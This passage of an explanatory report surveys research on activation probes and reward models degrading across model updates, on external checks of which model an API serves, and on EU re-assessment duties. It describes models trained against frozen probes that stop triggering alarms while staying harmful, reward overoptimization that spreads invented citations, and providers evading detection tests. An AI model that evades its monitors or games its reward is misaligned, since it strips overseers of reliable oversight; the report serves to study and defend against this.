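The probe's weights w define a direction in activation space, and the probe can't detect changes at right angles to it. An update to the model can turn the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts away from that direction. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because graders score what the model writes, and later layers can adapt to changes in how earlier layers represent a prompt.

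The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with averages two standard deviations apart, the AUC is 0.92. If an update then rotates the difference between the groups by an angle θ, the separation in the old probe's scores is multiplied by cos θ. Its AUC falls to 0.89 at 30 degrees, 0.76 at 60 and 0.50 at 90. The two groups are still as far apart as before, so a new probe would reach 0.92 again.

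### How often updates break a monitor

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens in two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan fitted four probes to the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. After freezing the probes, Duan tested them on the models after twelve kinds of update.

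Five of the updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. One LoRA run taught the model to follow general instructions, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to remove personal information from text. Duan tested each run with the extra weights kept separate and then merged into the originals, which made six updates. The seventh, QLoRA, applied the refusal training to a model already stored in 4 bits.

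Duan tested every probe at six layers and refitted it on five samples of the training prompts, for a total of 2,520 cases. A large drop means the AUC fell by at least 0.05.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
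| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning often harmed the monitors, but quantization rarely did, even though Kaya found that quantization can change what a model refuses. The evidence is narrower than the number of cases suggests, because the merged models are near-copies of the separate ones. The fine-tuning results come from eight distinct combinations of model and training. However, Duan repeated the refusal training with three random seeds and got similar results.

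Large drops were also much more common for some monitors than for others. Across all updates, they occurred in 57% of cases for the personal information monitor, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. These figures include quantization and therefore understate the rate for fine-tuning alone. Quantization caused only 16 large drops in the whole study, so at least 82% of the fine-tuning cases for the personal information monitor must have had a large drop.

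This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the model handled personal information. But the refusal monitor still mostly worked after refusal training, so retraining a behavior doesn't always break the monitor for it. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature of a text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad one such as harmfulness.

The signal had usually moved rather than disappeared. Duan fitted a new probe to the updated model in 42 cases, and the new probe typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC.

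### Repairing a monitor without labels

Fitting a new probe requires labeled examples, which can be expensive or sensitive. Duan tested a cheaper repair that leaves the probe alone and translates the new model's activations back into the old model's terms:

1. Run the same unlabeled prompts through both versions and save the activations from the layer that the probe reads.
2. Find a matrix A that turns each new activation into something close to the old one for the same prompt.
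3. From then on, multiply every new activation by A before the probe reads it.

A natural way to choose A is to minimize

Σ |A h_new(x) − h_old(x)|²,

with the sum running over the prompts x. If the update had rotated everything by 60 degrees, A would rotate it back. Nobody has to label the prompts, because the method only matches two activations of the same text. The developer does need the old weights, or activations saved from them.

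Duan tried this on 216 cases. In 105 of them the monitor didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but the actual results were much better. The personal information monitor's AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that A matched activations of different prompts, the monitors got worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt with itself.

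### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

AUC measures only the order of the scores, but a monitor in use also needs a threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but more harmless prompts reach the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, and the developer set the threshold so that 1% of these prompts trigger an alarm. If the update raises scores by one standard deviation, about 9% will.

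Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied 16 pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a probe for harmful prompts to the earlier model in each pair, set its threshold at 1% false alarms, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the later model. They also tested two of the pairs on a second dataset, making 18 comparisons. False alarms at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. No AUC changed by more than 0.006, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

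The false alarm rate rose most when the Mistral-7B base model became a chat model, from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911. A service with a million harmless requests a day would have about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Detection of harmful prompts also rose, from 40% to 79%, because their scores had increased as well.

The opposite error, missed detections, is more dangerous and easier to overlook. Between the first and second versions of Mistral's chat model, the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, and false alarms almost stopped. An operator who saw only the number of alarms might think that users had started behaving better. The AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, so it would not have revealed the problem.

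Eight of the nine comparisons in the first phase of the study failed, and all of these started from a base model. In the second phase, which mostly compared one chat model with the next, three of nine failed. The prompt format also changed between phases, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in failure rates. Still, the comparisons most like the step from version 900 to version 940 are reassuring. In four steps between later training stages of two open models, OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, false alarms changed by at most 22%.

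However, even a short update can cause large errors. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three datasets, and the largest errors in all three appeared after only 25 training steps. After training on one safety dataset, false alarms at the worst-affected layer reached 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times after general instruction training. This may be because safety training moves even harmless prompts toward the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

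The developer can check whether a monitor's false alarm rate has changed by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the new version and counting the alarms. Across 156 combinations of model pair, dataset and layer, this check detected 94% of the cases in which false alarms had doubled or halved, while a check based on Duan's AUC criteria detected 2%. The alarm count also correctly indicated no such change in 89% of the remaining cases.

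Resetting the threshold on the same stored prompts brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine first-phase comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In the Mistral base-to-chat example, the monitor caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update, 79% after it with the old threshold, and 35% after it with the new threshold.

Realignment did not reliably fix the threshold. Duan doesn't state how to fit the matrix A, so Shire and Kim tried two standard methods. Ridge regression, which allows any matrix but penalizes large entries, left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests. The Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections, did so in 13 of 27. A developer who realigns a monitor therefore still has to count its false alarms and probably reset the threshold.

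### Monitors that survived larger changes

Some probes keep working after much more training than a LoRA run. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to four base models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

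The prompts came from XSTest, a public set of safe and unsafe requests that contain the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Simple geometry predicts that the probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation on the reasoning models, but they kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was at right angles to the direction the probes read. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC, so a developer can't judge a monitor by the angle alone.

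The threshold was again less reliable than the ranking. On the base models, the probes at their default setting flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. On the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68%.

Evidence also comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that predict whether a model will solve a task. One probe, a small neural network that read every layer, was fitted to OLMo-3 7B after 200,000 training steps. It had an AUC of 0.76 on that version and 0.75 on the last pretraining checkpoint, more than a million steps later. Linear probes did little better than guessing even on the version they were fitted to, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary safety monitors.

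In the same study, Liu and colleagues added random noise to one checkpoint's weights, which lowered its average score on the tasks from 50% to 29%. The probe still ranked the tasks almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.79. But it predicted an average score of 46%, so it missed most of the decline.

| Study | Update | What the frozen probe detects | Ranking after the update | Alarm rate or predicted level |
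|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | LoRA fine-tuning | four safety targets, at six layers | large drop in 45% of cases | no test at a fixed threshold |
| Shire and Kim | public releases and training stages | harmful prompts, at the best layer | AUC changed by at most 0.006 | false alarms doubled or halved in 11 of 18 comparisons |
| Tsatsos | distillation and chat training | unsafe prompts, at the best layer | AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 | more false alarms on distilled models |
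| Liu and colleagues | pretraining | success on a task, from all layers | AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.75 | missed most of a decline caused by noise |

### Why the results differ

Duan's results look much worse than the others partly because they average over six layers, including some where the signal may be fragile. Shire and Kim, like Tsatsos, report mainly on layers chosen because a probe worked well there. At other layers, Shire and Kim also saw the AUC fall, by as much as 0.11.

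What a monitor is meant to detect also matters. Duan's refusal monitor, the most stable of the four, used prompts from XSTest, as did Tsatsos's study, so the two studies mostly agree on similar material. Duan's personal information monitor had the worst results, and neither Tsatsos nor Shire and Kim tested anything like it.

Duan's probes also read only the last token of the prompt, whereas the other two studies averaged over several tokens or all of them. When Shire and Kim read only the last position, the AUC fell by almost 0.05 after one update that had caused no loss with averaging. They had also chosen the layer again for that test, so the token position may not fully explain the drop. They consider the gap between their fine-tuning results and Duan's unexplained.

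None of these experiments tested a safety monitor across a long run of reinforcement learning, which is how the imaginary developer gets from version 900 to version 940. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely changed from the base model's. In the 2026 study *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, however, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

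Training can also make a signal easier to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B with probes that separate true statements from false ones. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model, and later training reduced it further. A developer who keeps an old probe because it still works may therefore be missing out on a more accurate one.

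A monitor that reads prompts can also keep working while the model becomes less safe. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which a probe still detected harmful requests, but this did not guarantee that the model still refused them.

### Why reward models age

A reward model has its own weights, so a change in the policy's activations can't affect it. It becomes unreliable because the policy starts to write different answers. The developer trains it on pairs of answers from an early version, with a label for the better one. The standard method assumes that

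probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the score that the reward model gives. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels, which gives it little information about answers that the early version hardly ever wrote.

Reinforcement learning then seeks out exactly those gaps. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the early version:

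R(y) − β ln(new probability of y / old probability of y).

The optimal policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β). Suppose the early version cites an invented source in one answer out of 1,000, and the reward model overrates those answers by 5 points. All answers are otherwise equally good.

| Policy | Share of answers with an invented source | Average error of the reward model |
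|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.1% | 0.005 points |
| Trained with β = 1 | 13% | 0.65 points |
| Trained with β = 0.5 | 96% | 4.8 points |

The reward model is the same in every row. It looked almost perfect on the early answers because its mistake was rare, and training made the mistake common. The update directly reinforces whatever the reward model overrates, so an engineer can't argue that it is unrelated to the mistake, as they can argue that most updates are unrelated to leaking passwords.

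Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this effect, called overoptimization, in 2022. Human labels are too expensive for testing every stage of training, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model labeled the answers used to train smaller reward models, then judged the policies trained against those smaller models. Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but the gold score improves only up to a point. Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

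### Retraining the reward model

The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy. In the example with β = 1, about 130 of every 1,000 new answers would contain an invented source, so labelers would have plenty of chances to mark those answers down.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer in each pair. They trained a new reward model, much smaller than the gold model, on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

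The reward models matched the gold model's preferences more closely with each round, and overoptimization tended to decrease. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method.

Training the reward model on comparisons from every round worked far better than the alternatives, such as training on only the latest ones. This is probably because the latest answers contain only the policy's current mistakes. If the policy has stopped inventing sources, the latest comparisons contain no examples of it, and a reward model trained on them alone might reward it again. Keeping all the comparisons makes each round of reward model training take longer than the last.

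Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from overoptimizing an early reward model, even when the later reward model was better. Restarting from the original policy each round was more reliable, but it discarded what the policy had learned and limited how far training could go. The models were small and another model supplied the labels, so the number of useful rounds could differ for a commercial chatbot.

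### Training against a probe

A developer can also use an activation monitor as a reward model, by training the policy to avoid its alarms. This puts the monitor under much more pressure than an ordinary update. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tried it on two chat models that answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals. After each update, the experimenters did one of three things with the probe:

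- In the frozen regime, they left it unchanged.
- In the continuously updated regime, they trained it a little further on the model's new activations.
- In the retrained regime, they discarded it and fitted a new one.

The frozen probes soon stopped raising alarms, and the training loss fell to zero. But the models remained harmful, with scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had all shifted in the same direction, which put the harmful ones on the safe side of the probe's boundary, though the two groups were still easy to tell apart. Shire and Kim found the same threshold failure, but here training caused it by rewarding the model for avoiding alarms.

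Continuously updated probes did reduce harmfulness, and retrained probes gave similar results. The directions of both had to rotate by up to about 90 degrees over 50 training steps to follow the signal. In a separate experiment, updated probes raised a reasoning model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

The less harmful models, however, explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one offered a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe could penalize signs of harm, but it gave the model no example of a good answer.

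### Answers that the monitored model did not write

Many monitors read the model's answers as well as the prompts. An update can affect these monitors by changing how the model represents the same text and by changing what it writes. In a small comparison by Duan, the AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read answers and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts.

Developers often fit these probes to answers from a public dataset, because a well-behaved model produces few harmful answers. The probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* were fitted to such a dataset, and each update reused the same answers with fresh activations. This can work well, as harmfulness probes fitted this way reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 on answers that the original models wrote.

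It worked less well for honesty. A probe fitted to one set of honest and dishonest answers had an AUC of 0.99 on similar examples but only 0.73 on a different honesty test. Training against probes then changed each of these figures by 0.04 at most. The choice of test examples affected the AUC far more than the change of version did, and a developer who tests a monitor only on examples like those it was fitted to could miss this effect.

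The paper's main reassurance has the same limitation. New probes could still detect harmfulness after training, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the original 0.88 to 0.89, but the test used answers from the dataset. It shows that the trained model still represents harm in text that someone else wrote, not that a probe would catch the model's own harmful answers. To test that, the developer would need to collect harmful answers that the trained model still gives, perhaps by using jailbreaks, and check how many the probe flags.

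Monitors that read only text are easier to move to a new model, since they don't depend on its activations. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a text monitor's measured performance also depends on the model version.

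## Checking from outside which model is being served

The developer in the imaginary release knows that its servers run version 940, and it can load version 900 again to compare the two. A customer, researcher or regulator sees only a model name and the replies. To apply a published test result to those replies, an outsider needs three things:

1. an identifier in the evaluation that always refers to the same snapshot
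2. the same identifier in the API's reply
3. a way to confirm that the identifier is truthful

It is hard for outsiders to confirm which model a provider is serving. Many APIs return a model name with each reply, but the provider's server fills in that name, and it could stay the same if a fault caused the server to run different weights. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "chain of custody" for a link that outsiders can check between the evaluated model and the served one.

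### What providers publish

Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts that serve models from several developers. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations, plus four for hosts only.

| What the company offers | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Safety results with figures | 7 |
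| Documentation of a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 |
| A public map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot in the API | 1, in part |
| A way to trace an API reply to the evaluation of the served snapshot | 0 |

Even when testing is extensive, the published results don't always identify the version tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has forty pages on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't state which snapshot produced the results, so a customer can pin a version without knowing whether the safety figures apply to it.

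Anthropic came closest, since its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, and the API offers fixed model names. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic that the API serves the weights each name refers to.

The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from the deployment's contents that changes if the contents do. A customer can record the hash during a test and request the same deployment later. This removes the ambiguity of names, but a customer who sees only replies still has to trust Replicate to run the deployment that the hash identifies.

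The scorecard measures what companies disclose. A zero means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence, but the company could still be tracking every snapshot carefully in private. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author checked them against the evidence without rescoring the companies. The paper also gives inconsistent counts, three and four, of the companies that document behavior changes in existing models. The main finding is still fairly secure, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples on every question where all the companies scored zero.

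The total scores are a poor guide to whether outsiders can verify anything. Cohere scored 22 of 35 points, the highest percentage of the nine, yet its terms of use forbid benchmarking. Five other companies have broader clauses against competing products that might also rule out benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. An outsider may therefore need the company's permission to run the tests that could replace the missing chain.

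### How many answers a comparison takes

The simplest of these tests compares an API's responses at two times. Suppose a regulator sent version 940 a set of harmful requests at launch, and it refused 99% of them. Six months later, the regulator wants to know whether the refusal rate has dropped to 97%, which would mean three times as many harmful answers.

The regulator has to choose a significance level, which is the chance that the test reports a change when there is none, and a power, which is the chance that it notices a real change of a given size. With a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of answers from each date is

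n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.03) / (0.99 − 0.97)² ≈ 765.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. If the refusal rate has dropped, the regulator can expect about 8 harmful answers in the first set and 23 in the second. Detecting a drop from 99% to 98% takes about 2,300 answers from each date.

The regulator must collect the first set at launch, because the old version may be gone by the time anyone suspects a change. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At a 5% significance level, weekly tests of an unchanged model will produce two or three a year.

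### Comparing whole answers

A refusal test covers only one behavior, which the regulator has to choose in advance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers instead. They collect answers to the same prompts from the API and from a reference, which can be a copy of the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sets is then

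average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If both sets come from the same policy, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, an auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the sets and recompute the distance.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) at a significance level of 5%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could also detect fine-tuning on code from answers to Wikipedia prompts, because the fine-tuning had changed those answers too.

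In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (separate API services) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't show what causes a difference, which could be quantization, a different setting or a bug.

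Two different policies can have a distance of zero. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, while another answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the distance is zero, even though they never give the same answer.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

An outsider who wants to know when a model changes has to test it often, which makes cost important. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced each request to almost nothing. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so the method averages several samples from each period and computes

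S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|.

A prompt this short can work because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter most of the weights, which affects the reply to almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, some changed by a single step of fine-tuning. The table gives each test's AUC for telling changed models from unchanged ones.

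| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 are therefore plausible but mostly unconfirmed. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no suspected changes, but the alarm threshold was high enough to miss small ones.

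The main obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method that needs only the output tokens. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are tied as the most likely. At a temperature of zero, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts its first token varies between the two. Exact ties should be very rare in theory, but rounding makes them common enough to find on about three quarters of 131 endpoints.

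Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break a tie between tokens, after which the model always outputs the same one. The monitor sends five prompts that produced ties, three times each. If two tokens are still equally likely, the same one will come up all three times in a quarter of cases. If all five ties are intact, the chance of this happening on every prompt is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

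Running such tests hourly would cost about 52 cents a year for an inexpensive endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model.

### Providers that try to pass the test

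These tests work best if the provider treats test requests like any others. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined what happens if it wants to serve a cheaper model without anyone noticing. Quantization alone defeated several simple checks:

- Classifiers trained to recognize a model by its writing style did no better than guessing when they had to tell 8-bit copies from the originals. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy.
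- Asking the model what it is revealed at most its family and developer. A system prompt telling it to give another name usually worked.
- Benchmark scores barely moved. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its 8-bit copy 77.8%.

Model equality testing did better on large models, but a provider can weaken it by sending only some requests to the substitute. The distance the test measures shrinks with the square of the substitute's share, so replacing a fifth of the answers reduces it to a twenty-fifth. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the test's power at that share was about 5%, no better than chance. For services that relay requests to a model, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of the replies comes from a substitute.

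A provider could also recognize well-known test questions, or a prompt that is just "x", and send only those to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to users is robust against a determined provider. The tests are still worth running, because many of the known incidents were faults or undisclosed updates, and a provider can't hide a fault it doesn't know about.

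### Recomputing logged answers

A stricter check is possible for anyone who has the weights. A model picks its tokens at random, but the random numbers come from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to check logged answers. In many inference engines, the model chooses the token with the highest value of

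raw score + T × random number,

where T is the temperature. A verifier with the same weights, settings and seed can recompute these values and should arrive at almost the same answer. If its top token differs from the logged one, the verifier measures the gap between their values. A gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding, whereas a gap of 3 would probably need another explanation.

In experiments, over 98% of the tokens matched when the provider had followed the specification. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the engine's intermediate results in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The check takes little compute because the verifier can process a finished answer in one pass and needs only a random sample of answers to find a persistent fault.

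The method tolerates rounding, but this tolerance makes small errors harder to find when honest machines differ a lot. For one mixture-of-experts model running on two types of chip, the standard version couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. It could when the verifier used the same type of chip as the provider.

Recomputation is also harder to fool than a check of average probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider can quantize a model and adjust its temperature until the average log-probability looks right. This trick fails when the outsider knows the seed, because the seed determines nearly every token. Without the seed, an outsider can check answers at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests.

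Customers can use this method on open-weight models but not on closed ones, whose weights they don't have. The developer of a closed model can recompute its own traffic, which might have exposed Anthropic's 2025 server faults sooner. A regulator could require the developer to log the seeds and let a trusted auditor recompute a sample of the traffic on the developer's premises.

### Attestation by hardware

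Attestation can link an evaluation to a reply without giving the outsider the weights. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. The chip computes hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them with a key that can't leave the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply this to safety tests in two stages:

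1. The developer loads the weights into a protected environment and the auditor loads the test. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the weights and the test to the result.
2. To serve users, another protected environment loads the model and compares its hash with the published record. If they match, each user receives a signed statement with the reply, which links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

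This gives the outsider all three things on the list without making the weights or the test questions public. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, also covers closed weights. Its server software is open source, so outsiders can confirm that the server computes the hash of the weights correctly.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues produced only 1.84 tokens per second with a small Llama model, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, mostly because its protected environment ran on general-purpose processors. Cai and colleagues tested a protected environment on an H100 graphics chip, where it reduced total throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Speed is therefore no longer a strong objection for models that fit on one such chip.

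Hardware attestation also requires outsiders to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into protected environments. The signed statement covers only what the environment measured. If the statement contains only a hash of the weights, the provider can still change the system prompt or a filter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore includes the system prompt in the statement.

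Schnabl and colleagues also let a developer use a signature to prove that a quantized copy came from a particular original, so that a test of the copy can stand in for a test of the original. But the signature doesn't prove that the two behave the same way, and Kaya's experiments showed that a 4-bit copy can refuse different requests than its original does.

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights and hidden prompts without revealing them. After a reply, the provider produces a proof that it has a computation that matches the commitment and generated the reply. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip, so proving every reply from a large commercial model is still far from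 practical.

The proof checks only a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times the resources. The developer would also have to run the published safety tests on the committed model. Otherwise, the proof would only show that the provider keeps serving the same untested version.

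### What a clean result leaves open

A test that compares replies can find a difference on the prompts it uses, but finding none doesn't prove the models are the same. Suppose the regulator collects 765 answers from each date and the refusal rate is 99% both times. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about one percentage point, so harmful answers could still have doubled from 1% to 2%. The regulator should report that margin instead of saying that nothing has changed.

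The margin also applies only to requests like those in the test. Sending "x" every hour is a good way to notice new weights or a new system prompt, since both are likely to affect every reply. It will miss a change to a filter that reacts only to questions about hacking, or a router that sends only those questions to another model. Sending "x" more often won't help, because neither affects the reply to it.

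An alarm does not always indicate a safety problem, because a sensitive test can react to a new type of chip that has no noticeable effect on users. An outsider can run a cheap test every hour and, after an alarm, resend a stored set of harmful requests and compare the answers with those the launch model gave. Since the cheap test can miss a change to a filter, it also makes sense to resend the harmful requests occasionally without an alarm.

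## When a changed model must be tested again

An outside test can show that a served model has changed, but laws and company policies determine whether the developer has to repeat its safety assessment. Suppose the developer in the imaginary release trains version 940 for another month and replaces it with version 960. Most of these laws and policies use words such as "material" or "substantially", so the developer makes the first judgment about whether the safety report on version 940 still counts.

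### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to fulfill these duties. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the Code to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They must also send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

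The company must update the report and repeat the assessment if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

- A condition that the company itself listed in advance as one that would break the justification has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for example through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute".
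- People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Version 940 could therefore need a new assessment even if its weights haven't changed, for example because a competitor's similar model has caused a serious incident.

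If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If something else triggers the update, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time". It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month.

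The Code defines "model" broadly and doesn't require the tested snapshot to be identical to the released one. In a risk assessment, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any in wide use. A 4-bit copy that millions of people use should therefore be assessed. The report must also describe how the versions on sale differ in their risks and safeguards.

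Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

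However, these powers don't define "materially". Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

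### Similar models and derived models

A developer can save work if a version is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under the Code, three things must hold for each risk:

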